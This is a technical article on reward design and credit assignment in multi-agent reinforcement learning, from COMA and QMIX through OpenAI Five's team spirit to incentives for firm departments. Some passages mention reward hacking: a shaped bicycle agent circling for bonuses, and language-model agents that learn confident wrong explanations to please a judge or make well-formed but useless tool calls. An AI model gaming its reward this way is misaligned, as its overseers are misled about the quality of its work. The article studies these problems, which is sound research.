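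The weights had been a problem for the Aristocrat reward. Wolpert and Lawson point out that they should be the agent's own action probabilities, but an agent that starts learning from the new reward changes its behaviour, and the reward is then no longer the Aristocrat reward for the probabilities it has now. COMA avoids this circle because of how policy gradients work. An agent raises or lowers the probability of an action c in proportion to the reward times the gradient ∇log π<sub>i</sub>(c). The average effect of subtracting a baseline b that does not depend on c is

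Σ<sub>c</sub> π<sub>i</sub>(c) · ∇log π<sub>i</sub>(c) · b = b · ∇Σ<sub>c</sub> π<sub>i</sub>(c) = b · ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline therefore changes the noise in the update but not its average direction, whatever weights are used to compute the baseline.

Evaluating the critic for every joint action would be impossible in a large group, since even five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Foerster and colleagues instead feed the other agents' actions into the critic network, which outputs one value for each of the remaining agent's ten actions.

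Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and could see no farther than a unit's firing range. All agents received the same reward, based mainly on damage dealt and taken. The table gives average win percentages against the game's built-in opponent. The independent learners used a critic that took only one agent's observations and action at a time, and their column shows the better of two versions. The "ordinary baseline" method used a central critic but subtracted the same estimate of the state's value for every agent.

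| Scenario | Hand-written rule | Independent learners | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points, and the central critic usually added more, 8 to 27. In the mixed scenario, the average COMA team did worse than a simple rule under which units advance and attack one enemy at a time. The teams were small, and Foerster and colleagues found that coordinating exploration was the main obstacle to larger ones.

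With an exact critic, COMA's signal would rank an agent's actions just as Q does. In practice a learned critic supplies both terms, which can reverse that ranking. The critic must also give accurate values for actions that the agents rarely take, and its training targets move because they contain its own earlier estimates. Castellini (2022), in *Improved Representations for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes that COMA has performed poorly in practice and attributes this to the critic.

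### Differencing the reward itself

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) applies the difference to the reward at each step instead of to Q. Its method, Dr.Reinforce, subtracts the average reward over the agent's own actions, as the Aristocrat reward does, and sums the results over the rest of the episode. If the reward function is unknown, the variant Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict it, which is ordinary regression with fixed targets. The variant uses the real reward in the first term and the network only to compute the average it subtracts.

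Castellini and colleagues tested Dr.Reinforce, which uses the exact reward function, and Dr.ReinforceR, which estimates it with a network, on a 10 × 10 grid with teams of three or more agents. In one game the agents had to spread out over landmarks, and in the other they had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.Reinforce learned good behaviour at every team size. Dr.ReinforceR did about as well in the prey game. In the landmark game it matched Dr.Reinforce with three agents but fell behind with more, and the network's errors for rarely tried actions also grew. It still beat COMA and a version of Colby and colleagues' method. In the prey game with five or eight agents, COMA did worse than even independent learners. Castellini and colleagues tuned the learning rates only for teams of three, which may explain some of the weaker results with larger teams.

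In tests with artificial noise in the baseline's values, symmetric noise mostly cancelled out. Blanking out some of the values did more harm, particularly in the landmark game, where nearly every state has its own reward.

Castellini and colleagues also offer a proof that the average update is the same as under the team reward, and that learning therefore converges to a local optimum. They treat the subtracted sum as independent of the agent's current action, but the sum runs over later states, which that action can change. The baseline at each later step averages over the agent's own policy, so that step's difference is zero on average, whatever state the group has reached. An action therefore earns credit, on average, only for its effect on the reward at the same step.

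In the earlier example of agents A and B, A's choice of X is worth 1 today, while Y is worth nothing today and 2 tomorrow, when B copies it. If A currently picks each half the time, Dr.Reinforce gives A +0.5 for X and −0.5 for Y today. Tomorrow's reward depends only on B, so it cancels out of A's difference reward, and A learns to choose X. Under COMA, the critic's values are 1 for X and 2 for Y because Q includes tomorrow's reward, so A receives −0.5 for X and +0.5 for Y. Q is harder to learn, but it includes the later effects that a difference in immediate reward leaves out. This problem does not appear in the landmark game because moving towards a free landmark is rewarded immediately.

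### Splitting the team's value into local ones

Another family of methods starts from the team reward and learns local values that add up to it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) gives each agent a network Q<sub>i</sub> that takes only the agent's own observations and action, and trains all the networks together so that

Q<sub>tot</sub> = Q<sub>1</sub> + Q<sub>2</sub> + … + Q<sub>n</sub>

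matches the group's future reward. Nobody designs the individual values. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest Q<sub>i</sub>, and because the total is a sum, the separate choices also give the highest total. In its experiments this did much better than agents learning separately from the team reward, and better than one central learner. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that Q<sub>i</sub> is strictly speaking not a value, since by itself it does not predict any reward.

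A sum is more restrictive than it needs to be. The separate choices give the best joint action whenever Q<sub>tot</sub> never falls as any Q<sub>i</sub> rises, that is, if

∂Q<sub>tot</sub> / ∂Q<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 for every agent i

*QMIX* (2018) enforces this with a second network that can combine the local values using any increasing function. That function can depend on the state of the whole system, which is available during training.

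Each Q<sub>i</sub> passes both tests, since it is aligned with Q<sub>tot</sub> and does not respond to the other agents' simultaneous actions. As shown earlier, a signal can have both properties only if an agent's best action never depends on what the others are doing. Value decomposition therefore gets its clean signal by assuming that the group's value has this form, and the fit is inaccurate where the true value does not.

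Suppose two robots can each lift a crate or wait in one of two places. The group gets 10 if both lift and 0 if both wait. If only one lifts, the crate is damaged and the group gets −12. If both try their three actions equally often, lifting earns a robot (10 − 12 − 12)/3 = −4.67 on average, and either kind of waiting earns (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. The sum of local values that best fits these payoffs gives each robot a higher value for waiting, so both wait and the group gets 0 instead of 10. A combination that increases with each local value can't represent these payoffs either, because lifting is better than waiting only when the other robot lifts. These restrictions matter less when agents can observe each other before acting. A robot that sees its partner reach for the crate can then have a high local value for lifting.

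These methods date from 2017 to 2020. Work from 2026 mostly still aims to give each agent a separate signal, but gets that signal from other sources. COSAC, described earlier, fits the team reward as a sum of individual parts, even though this introduces bias. Yang and Liu's method takes much of its signal from an engineering model of an efficient system.

Le and Ta start from local rewards and a graph of which agents depend on which. If the global objective is the sum of the agents' local rewards, the team's policy gradient for agent i splits into one term per local reward, each measuring how agent i's choices affect that reward. The terms for agents it cannot influence are zero on average and contribute only noise. Leaving them out makes the update less noisy and keeps it aligned with the global objective, provided the graph is right. If the graph is missing a link, the agent receives no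 credit or blame for its effect on that neighbour, which is the same fault the local reward has.

### When one agent makes no difference alone

In a *tightly coupled* task, the team earns a reward only when several agents act together. Suppose a point of interest is worth 1 if at least three rovers observe it at once, and 0 otherwise. A rover observing that point receives a difference reward of 1 if exactly two others are also observing it, and 0 otherwise.

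The difference reward is still perfectly factored, since G is flat in the same places, but a rover gains nothing by being the first or second to arrive when three are needed. If ten other rovers are each at the point 5 per cent of the time, independently, exactly two of them are there in about 7.5 per cent of steps. If the point needs six rovers, exactly five of the others are there about once in 16,000 steps. The team reward is flat in the same places and noisier, and the local reward is flat as well unless it is defined to count failed attempts.

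Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, address such tasks by adding imaginary agents. An ordinary difference reward compares G with its value when the agent is missing. D++ compares it with the value G would have if k copies of the agent were present as well, and divides the gain by k:

[G(z with k copies of agent i added) − G(z)] ÷ k

The agent receives this amount, computed with the smallest number of copies that raises G, if it is larger than the ordinary difference reward. The rewards for the point that needs three rovers are as follows.

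| Rovers at the point | G | Difference reward of each | D++ reward of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lone rover now receives a reward for waiting, because adding two copies of it would complete the observation. The reward rises when a second rover arrives, so agents can learn the first steps of the joint behaviour before the whole group has completed it.

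This makes the reward somewhat less aligned with G. Suppose two rovers are waiting for a third, and a nearby point worth 0.5 needs only one observer. G would rise by 0.5 if one of them left, but that rover would give up a reward of 1 for one of 0.5, so it stays. If no third rover ever comes, both can wait indefinitely. D++ also assumes that the missing partners are like the agent itself. If a task needs one rover that drills and one that takes photographs, extra copies of the driller don't help.

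### Adding what the designer knows

A designer who knows roughly where the agents should go can build that knowledge into the reward, but a careless addition can teach the wrong behavior. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) cites the example of an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It learned to ride in circles because it received a bonus for every step it stayed upright.

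*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, that is high where the agent ought to be, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Here γ is the discount that the agent applies to later rewards. When the agent adds these bonuses up with its discounting, each state's potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the first and the last remain. If the last state always has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(first state) whatever the agent did in between. A rider that goes in a circle gains nothing.

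Shaping does not change the Nash equilibria, but it can change which one the group reaches. Improving the difference reward cannot rule out the poor equilibria described earlier, so shaping is a useful complement to it.

Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping in two ways. DRiP adds shaping from a hand-made potential to the difference reward. CaP adds shaping to the team reward and uses the clamped value of G as the potential, so it needs no more knowledge of the problem than a difference reward does.

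In the first test, 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach, each of which works best with seven visitors. DRiP converged 23.8 times as fast as the difference reward alone. But the potential assigned each agent to a section by its number, with seven agents on each of four sections and the rest on the fifth. This is the best arrangement, so the experiment mostly measured how fast agents follow good instructions. Other potentials worked less well, and one that favoured slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final result. CaP did better than the team reward, though in the one-step version it did worse than the team reward with the hand-made potential.

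The second test is fairer. Four agents started near the centre of a grid and had to observe four points near the corners, and the potential was the distance from the centre. On a 100 × 100 grid, observations from more than 10 cells away did not count, so an agent could wander for a long time without any signal. DRiP performed 196 per cent better there than the difference reward alone. The plain local reward also beat the plain difference reward on this grid, probably because every observer of a point gets a local reward while only the closest gets a difference reward, and because agents in this task seldom get in each other's way.

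Devlin and colleagues warn that the difference reward may change the equilibria in some problems, and recommend CaP where that matters. This is consistent with the earlier result for agents that act once. Over several steps, the other agents may react to an agent's earlier actions, and the clamped term then depends on that agent, as it does with A and B.

### Teams of language-model agents

When several language models work on one task, such as a planner that hands out work and others that search, write code and check, G usually measures whether the final answer is correct. Designers can give each agent credit by measuring how G changes when the agent is removed, by computing its Shapley value, or by asking another model to judge its work. All three methods can be tested for factoredness and learnability.

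Running the team again without an agent gives a baseline that does not depend on what the agent wrote, so the credit is factored on average. This takes one extra run per agent, and the result is noisy because language models give different answers to the same question. If the team succeeds 60 per cent of the time, finding out whether one agent adds 5 percentage points takes more than 500 runs with the agent and as many without it, by the 95 per cent standard used for the bar.

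A method that takes less computation is to delete the agent's messages from the record and keep the rest. This clamps the agent's own messages but not the rest of its effect set, such as later messages they influenced. If a planner suggests the right approach and a worker then carries it out, the worker's correct answer stays in the record and the planner gets zero credit.

Computing the difference reward by removing an agent can also give no signal, as happens in tightly coupled tasks. If two workers each find the answer, the team still succeeds when either one is removed, so both receive a difference reward of zero.

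**Shapley values.** The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is an agent's contribution averaged over every order in which the team could be assembled. Two workers get half the credit each whether either could find the answer alone or they can only find it together, so the reward carries a signal in both cases. The exact calculation needs a result for every possible subteam, which takes 31 runs for five agents and 1,023 for ten. Removing one agent at a time takes 6 and 11 runs.

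It is also not factored in general, because it gives an agent credit for what the agent would have achieved in teams that do not exist. Suppose one agent solves 70 per cent of tasks alone. A second agent can either solve the tasks too, with the same success rate alone, or check the first agent's answers, which is worth nothing alone.

| Second agent's role | Team success (G) | Credit by removal | Shapley value |
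|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task too | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Checks the first agent's answer | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The team does better with a checker, but an agent that learns from its Shapley value becomes a second solver. Shapley values are therefore a poor training signal for this agent, though they may still be a reasonable way to divide credit after the fact.

A model acting as judge can read the record and score each agent's contribution in a single pass, without reruns. The score depends mostly on the agent's own work, so it is easy to learn from, and it can reward a good step in a failed attempt. It is aligned only to the extent that the judge's ranking of an agent's possible messages matches their effect on the final answer. A confident but wrong explanation can score well, and training on the scores encourages agents to produce such explanations.

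Removal and Shapley values can be computed from a G that is checked against the correct answer, but a judge's scores need a separate check. One way to check them is to sample some tasks, replace one agent's message with an alternative, rerun the later steps, and count how often the judge's score and the success rate move in the same direction. This measures the degree of factoredness, with repeated runs in place of a simulator.

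The two tests also apply to the parts of the mixed training signal in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, described at the start. The shared reward for the final answer is factored but noisy. The tool-use reward depends almost entirely on the agent's own behaviour, so it is easy to learn, but an agent can raise it with well-formed calls that don't improve the answer. If its largest possible value is smaller than the reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, it can't by itself make a wrong answer earn more than a right one. The tool-use reward can still make the agents slower and more expensive, and this does not change a G that counts only correct answers.

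## Giving up some alignment for a clearer signal

When a designer can compute the difference reward, it is usually the best choice, because it is as aligned as the team reward and less noisy. Often the designer can't compute it, for instance because each agent observes only its own surroundings. The designer then has to choose between an aligned reward that is hard to learn from and a clearer reward that sometimes ranks an agent's actions in the wrong order.

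### When the clearer reward is ahead

More trials reduce the harm from noise but don't correct a wrong ranking. A partly aligned reward can therefore do better than a fully aligned one early in training and worse later.

Suppose an agent tries each of two actions n times and keeps the one with the higher average reward. If the reward is factored and has learnability Λ, the agent keeps the action that is better for G with probability Φ(Λ·√(n/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The visit counts in the earlier tables come from the same rule. Now suppose a second reward is almost free of noise but ranks the two actions correctly in only a fraction F of situations (its degree of factoredness). The second reward leads the agent to the better action more often as long as F > Φ(Λ·√(n/2)).

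The table applies this to the noisy bar, showing how many visits to each night it takes for a fully aligned reward to catch up with the clearer one.

| F of the clearer reward | Team reward, 25 bars (Λ = 0.066) | Wonderful Life reward (Λ = 0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 125 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 750 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 2,470 | 25 |

If the only fully aligned option is a team reward shared by 500 agents, a designer has good reason to accept a reward that is aligned nine times in ten. If the Wonderful Life reward is available, giving up that alignment helps only in the first few trials.

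The rule treats all wrong rankings as equally harmful, but some may be worse than others, as with the sign-reversed local reward in the two-night bar.

### Scoring rewards when agents see only part of the system

Agogino and Tumer scored the candidate rewards for their thirty simulated rovers on both properties. They combined the degree of factoredness with a version of learnability that compares the actual state z with an alternative state z′:

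L<sub>i</sub>(z, z′) = |g<sub>i</sub>(z) − g<sub>i</sub>(z, with agent i's part taken from z′)| ÷ |g<sub>i</sub>(z) − g<sub>i</sub>(z, with everyone else's part taken from z′)|

The score for a state is the average over many alternatives. A value above 1 means that changing the agent's own part moves the reward more than changing everyone else's does.

Each rover has eight sensor readings. Four measure how many valuable points of interest are nearby, one for each direction, and the other four measure how close the other rovers are. Agogino and Tumer added up each set of four to get a map with the points-of-interest total on one axis and the rover total on the other. On this map they compared four rewards in a world with fifteen points of interest worth 3 each on one side and one worth 10 on the other.

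| Reward | Alignment | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | full | low, but sufficient close to points of interest |
| Local reward | low, and worse than chance in part of the map | unlimited |
| Difference reward, full information | full | usually better than the team reward |
| Difference reward from what the rover can observe | much higher than the local reward | higher than with full information |

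The last reward gives up some alignment for a clearer signal. A rover that can't see a closer rover gets credit for an observation that adds nothing to G, but the rovers it can't see no longer add noise to its reward. Wolpert and Lawson's experiments with partial observation, described earlier, showed the same pattern.

To choose from such a table, a designer can first drop every reward that another available reward matches or beats on both scores. Here the exact difference reward rules out the team reward, if the rovers can get the information it needs. If they can't, three rewards remain and the choice depends on how long the rovers can train. Agogino and Tumer write that any of the three standard rewards (team, local and difference) may be best for a particular problem. Their 2008 version of the work also used the maps to design new rewards for rovers with limited sensors.

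### Mixing an agent's own reward with the team's

A designer can also set the degree of alignment directly, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

reward of agent i = (1 − w) × own reward + w × average reward of the team

At w = 0 this is the agent's own reward. At w = 1 every agent receives the same average, which is a team reward if the individual rewards add up to G.

OpenAI used this mixture to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. A Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes and has two teams of five players, each controlling one character called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) calls the weight "team spirit". Some rewards go to a single hero, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold collected and −1 for dying. Others go to all five heroes on a team, such as 5 for winning the match.

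The table shows the effect of different weights in a team of five, assuming that each hero's individual rewards depend only on its own actions. The fourth column shows how much a teammate must gain for a hero to benefit from giving up one unit of its own reward. The last column shows the 1999 learnability ratio.

| Weight w | Credit per unit the hero earns | Credit per unit a teammate earns | Teammate's gain needed | Learnability ratio |
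|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no gain is enough | unlimited |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.5 |

OpenAI started the weight at 0.3 and raised it to 1.0 over the ten months of training. Berner and colleagues write that they ultimately care about performance at a weight of 1, but that a lower weight "reduces gradient variance in early training". The lower weight gives the heroes a clearer signal while they learn to move and fight individually.

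They tested this idea only in early training. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which a simple scripted player scores 100 and the finished system scored above 250. A weight of 0 gave the fastest learning up to a rating of about 125, and a weight of 0.5 was fastest at 150 and 175. They expected a weight of 1 to be best later on but did not test it. On day 13 of a second full training run, they began to raise the weight from 0.3 to 0.8. They planned to go on to 1.0, but the new system matched OpenAI Five's skill before they got that far, so full alignment was not needed to reach that level.

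Unlike the agents in Wolpert and Tumer's collectives, the five heroes in OpenAI Five do not learn separately, because copies of one neural network control them all. Even at a weight of 1, the reward was not fully aligned with winning. Berner and colleagues found by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55 per cent of its games against the unchanged version, although its total reward stayed about the same. To their surprise, training on wins and losses alone worked and produced a player with a rating of 155, but it needed far more data than training on the detailed rewards.

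### Why the right weight depends on the group

The fourth column of the table follows a simple formula. In a group of N agents, an agent benefits from giving up one unit if another agent gains more than

1 + N(1 − w)/w

A weight of 0.8 corresponds to a gain of 2.25 units in a team of five and 126 in a group of 500. To keep the gain at 2.25, the weight has to rise to 0.94 with 20 agents and 0.9975 with 500. A weight that worked for a small team therefore cannot be reused for a large one.

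The effect can be sharp, as in the two-night bar with twenty agents. If each agent receives the mixture of its equal share and the group's average share, and the agents move one at a time, they settle as follows.

| Weight w | Where the agents settle | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or less | 10 and 10 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 6 and 14 | 0.94 |
| 0.97 | 5 and 15 | 1.05 |
| 0.98 | 4 and 16 | 1.13 |
| 0.995 | 3 and 17 | 1.16 |

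Ninety per cent of the way to the team reward, the agents do no better than with the purely local reward.

Mixing doesn't always give a clearer signal either. In the noisy bar, the local and team rewards favour different nights, so they partly cancel when mixed. At a weight of about 0.986 they cancel completely, and the agent can learn nothing about which night is better. At 0.99 the mixture favours the right night, but its learnability is only about 0.09, compared with 0.34 for the team reward alone. A mixture helps when the agent's own reward and G usually agree, as they do in Dota 2, where a hero that collects gold and stays alive is normally helping its team.

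### Partly selfish agents that do better

Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how selfish agents can be before the best outcome stops being an equilibrium. Write α for an agent's weight on the shared reward. Suppose the agent could deviate from the best joint action, which would raise its individual reward by δ<sub>own</sub> and change the shared reward by δ<sub>shared</sub>, a negative number. The agent will not deviate if

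α > δ<sub>own</sub> ÷ (δ<sub>own</sub> − δ<sub>shared</sub>)

At the best split in the two-night bar, an agent that leaves the busy night gains 0.260, while the average share falls by 0.0015. The formula gives a threshold of 0.994, which is why the split of 3 and 17 appears only at the end of the table. The condition ensures that the best outcome is an equilibrium, but the agents may still settle at another equilibrium.

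In their experiments, each agent had a preferred way of doing the task. Its individual reward measured how closely it followed that preference and was not a share of G. In the first task, four predators had to surround a prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and the shared reward, given only at the end of an episode, was +1 for a capture and −1 for a failure. Three of the four available preferences were known hunting strategies, and the fourth was to move at random.

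Durugkar and colleagues tried 23 combinations of preferences with a wide range of weights. Agents that cared only about the shared reward were not the best group in either of the two tasks. To find good weights, they used a search method that trains a group, records its score and picks the next weights to try. After 34 training runs on the predator task, the best weights on the shared reward were 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35. Predators with these weights needed 17.68 steps on average to catch the prey, which was more than twice as good as the strongest baseline. In the second task, four agents each chose a note to form a sequence of chords. After 29 runs, the best weights were 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49, and that group scored more than three times as well as one that cared only about the shared reward.

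The predators' result is probably due largely to the hunting strategies, which guided the agents in catching the prey at every step, while the shared reward gave no signal until the end. In this respect the strategies resemble the hand-made potentials described earlier. But some selfishness also helped agents that preferred to move at random, and the hunting strategies can't explain that.

### Setting or learning the weight

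The search tunes the weight like any other setting, so every candidate takes a full training run. It also gave different weights to different agents, which a single team-spirit number does not allow. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) calls training on a mixture of selfish and social rewards the simplest way to balance the two. Its example is road traffic, where each driver has its own destination but must not endanger the others.

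In more recent work, *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the team's objective has several conflicting parts, and each agent learns its own weighting of them during training, so that different agents can make complementary trade-offs. Wang and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, these differences improve the team's objective, and they report better results in several simulated tasks and a traffic-control scenario. However, the weights balance one objective against another rather than an agent's own reward against the team's.

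Yang and Liu's method does choose between a noisy shared signal and a clear individual one. Their best weight on the shared reward falls towards zero as the group grows, whereas OpenAI's rose towards 1 during training. The difference arises because agents lose little by relying permanently on a good reference model, but a hero's own gold is only a rough guide to winning.

### Sharing a reward within a sub-team

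An agent can also share a reward with only some of the other agents. Wolpert and Tumer used the term *subworld* for a group of agents with a common reward, such as the routing agents with the same destination.

The 25 independent copies of the noisy bar show the effect of team size. Suppose each agent receives the total value of the bars its sub-team covers.

| Agents sharing a reward | Bars covered | Learnability | Visits to each night needed |
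|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.34 | 47 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.15 | 245 |
| 500 | 25 | 0.066 | 1,230 |

All three rewards are factored, because an agent cannot affect the bars that its reward leaves out. The larger teams therefore add only noise, so the smallest team is the best.

Sub-teams of fewer than 20 agents compete with each other. If two sub-teams of ten share a bar and each receives the sum of its members' shares, the members consider the crowding they cause for their own sub-team but not for the other. The agents can then settle at 6 and 14, where G is 0.94, but also at 8 and 12 or at 10 and 10. In the noisy bar, a sub-team needs at least 16 of the 20 agents before its reward favours the right night. The best sub-team size is therefore the number of agents that interact, and a designer who has to guess this number can guess too high or too low.

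In most systems, interactions have no sharp boundary. Suppose that choosing the second night raises the value of the agent's own bar by 0.048 but lowers the value of the bar next door by 0.01. The second night is still better overall. The agent needs about 150 visits to each night to learn this if the reward includes the neighbouring bar, compared with 47 if it doesn't, so leaving that bar out is clearly better here.

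If the harm to the neighbouring bar is 0.06, the first night is better overall by 0.012, and an agent whose reward leaves out that bar learns the wrong choice. But an agent whose reward includes both bars needs about 1,600 visits to learn the right one. A designer with less training time may do best to leave out the neighbouring bar and accept the small loss.

The dependence graphs of Le and Ta, described earlier, make the same kind of cut separately for each agent, so neighbouring agents can have overlapping groups. A related method, the coordination graph, links agents whose actions affect one another and lets them choose their actions together. Proper and Tumer's *Graphical Models in Continuous Domains for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* compares coordination graphs with difference rewards on a rover task and discusses when each works better alone and when the two work better together.

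### Telling the two failures apart

When the agents' rewards are too poorly aligned with G, G typically rises quickly and then stalls below its best value, or even falls, while the agents' own rewards hold steady. If the signal is too weak, G hardly moves at first, and the agents keep choosing almost at random because their estimates for different actions stay close together. Slow learning under the team reward, as in the seven-night bar, can look like a stall, so the curve of G alone may not be enough to tell the two problems apart.

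A more direct check is to change one agent's action in the state where the group has stalled and see how G and that agent's reward change. If noise is large, this requires repeated runs.

| Result of the best single change for G | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| G rises and the agent's reward falls | too little alignment | a higher weight on the team, or a larger sub-team |
| G and the reward both rise | too little signal | more trials, a difference reward, or a smaller sub-team |
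| neither changes | several agents have to act together | a reward for partial progress, as in D++ |
| G falls | a local maximum of G, perhaps a poor one | shaping, or a search method that accepts temporary losses |

By this check, the even split in the two-night bar belongs in the first row, and the poor equilibrium of the bar where one night counts double belongs in the last row.

Raising the weight on a stalled group can restart its progress, but the arrangement it then reaches depends on where it stalled. In the bar with a double night, the local reward leaves eleven agents on that night. That is few enough for the group to reach the best arrangement if the designer then switches to the team reward and the agents move one at a time. This schedule does better than using the team reward from the start, because agents that choose their starting nights by coin toss would sometimes end up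 in the poor arrangement. But its success here is lucky, because if the local reward had left thirteen agents on the double night, the same schedule would have led to the poor arrangement every time.

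## Setting incentives for departments whose decisions interact

Paying each department for its own results gives managers a local reward, and paying everybody for the company's results gives them a team reward. Managers often claim that departmental targets make a firm fast but incoherent. This sounds like the two-night bar, where agents with the local reward learned almost immediately to prefer the wrong night. Organisation researchers have tested versions of the claim in simulated firms since the early 2000s. Departmental incentives do keep those firms moving, but the reason differs from why agents in the bar learned so quickly from the local reward.

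### Decisions that depend on each other

Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006), in *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions*, describe strategy as a management team's search for a combination of decisions that performs well. The team faces many decisions, such as whether to broaden the product line or raise the advertising budget. Rivkin and Siggelkow picture each combination as a point on a landscape whose height is the firm's performance. Managers cannot survey the whole landscape, so they change a few decisions at a time and keep the changes that improve performance.

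The *NK model* produces such landscapes. The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised it to study evolution, and organisation researchers began using it in the 1990s. In the model, a firm makes N yes-or-no decisions. Each contributes a number between 0 and 1 to performance, and that number depends on the decision and on K of the others. A computer draws every possible contribution at random, and the firm's performance is the average of the N contributions.

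With N = 6 there are 64 combinations. If K is 0, each decision has a better setting whatever the firm does elsewhere, so a firm that changes one decision at a time and keeps each improvement will reach the best combination. If K is 5, changing any decision replaces all six contributions, so neighbouring combinations have unrelated performance. Each combination has a one in seven chance of outperforming all six of its neighbours, so there are about nine local peaks on average, and a firm can get stuck on any of them.

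The simplest case is a firm with two decisions that affect each other. Suppose sales decides whether to run promotions, and the factory chooses between a small, flexible production line and a large one. Promotions bring in a rush of orders that only the large line can fill. The large line is cheap to run when orders are steady and expensive when they are erratic.

| Sales | Factory | Sales's result | Factory's result | Firm's result (average) |
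|---|---|---|---|---|
| no promotions | small line | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| no promotions | large line | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| promotions | large line | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| promotions | small line | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

If each manager cares only about their own department's result, this firm never settles on a combination of decisions. Starting from the first row, the factory installs the large line, sales starts promotions, the factory goes back to the small line, and sales stops the promotions, which returns the firm to the first row. The firm's result averages 0.525 over this loop, although it reaches 0.65 each time around. No combination is a Nash equilibrium, as in matching pennies. Rivkin and Siggelkow write of "mutually destructive improvement efforts", in which each manager improves one department's result and lowers the others'.

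### When a departmental reward is factored

Let V<sub>A</sub> and V<sub>B</sub> be the results of two departments, and let the global objective G be their sum. (Dividing by two to get the average changes nothing here.) Manager A's departmental reward is

V<sub>A</sub> = G − V<sub>B</sub>

If none of A's decisions affects department B, the subtracted term V<sub>B</sub> does not depend on A's actions, so the departmental reward is a difference reward, fully aligned with G and free of B's noise. If A's decisions do affect B, the formula still holds, but V<sub>B</sub> is no longer a valid baseline because A can change it. A departmental reward can therefore become unfactored through interactions that cross a departmental boundary, but not through interactions within the department, because the manager's reward includes all of their effects.

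The departmental reward ranks two of A's options wrongly when the effect on B has the opposite sign from the effect on A and is larger. In the landscape with N = 6 and K = 5, and with three decisions in each department, changing any decision redraws the results of both departments. For two combinations picked at random, the effects on A and B have opposite signs half the time, and B's effect is larger in half of those cases. The departmental reward therefore ranks the options wrongly in exactly a quarter of cases, so its degree of factoredness is 0.75.

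That average does not show that the reward gets worse as the firm improves. Suppose both departments have reached an average contribution of 0.7, well above the 0.5 that random choices would give. A change that raises A's result will usually hurt B, because a fresh draw can lower B's result by much more than it can raise it. At that point, about 75 per cent of the changes that raise A's result lower G.

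A firm can pay managers partly for the other department's result, so that manager A receives V<sub>A</sub> + w·V<sub>B</sub>. The weight w is 0 for purely departmental incentives and 1 for firm-wide ones. In the fully interacting landscape, a weight of 0.5 raises the degree of factoredness from 0.75 to about 0.90. In the small firm with promotions, the loop continues for any weight below 0.43. Between 0.43 and 0.8, the firm settles on promotions with the large line, a combination worth 0.60. Sales gives up its promotions only when the weight is above 0.8, and the firm then stays at 0.65.

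Rivkin and Siggelkow write about search and stability, and don't use the words "factored" or "learnability". The organisation researchers who followed them have mostly used the same terms or written about coordination. It is unclear whether anyone in the field has applied Wolpert and Tumer's terms to departments.

### Managers who keep moving

Rivkin and Siggelkow's *Balancing Search and Stability* (2003) combines these elements in one simulation. Two managers each control three of a firm's six decisions. In every period, each manager considers some alternatives for their own department's decisions and judges them by a reward with a weight between 0 and 1, assuming that the other department's decisions will stay the same. A chief executive then either reviews the managers' proposals for their effect on the whole firm or approves them without review.

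With departmental incentives and no review, a firm can become less stable as its managers consider more options.

The number of Nash equilibria may explain this. Under departmental incentives, a combination of decisions is an equilibrium if each manager's current choice is the best for their department among the options they consider. A manager who can change only one decision at a time has four options, including the current one. In the fully interacting landscape, the chance that the current option is best is therefore one in four for each manager and one in sixteen for both, which gives four equilibria on average among the 64 combinations. If managers can compare all eight settings of their three decisions, the current one is less likely to be best, so there are fewer equilibria on average.

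| Options each manager compares | Equilibria, departmental incentives | Equilibria, firm-wide incentives |
|---|---|---|
| the present choice and three others | 4 | 9.1 |
| the present choice and all seven others | 1 | 4.3 |

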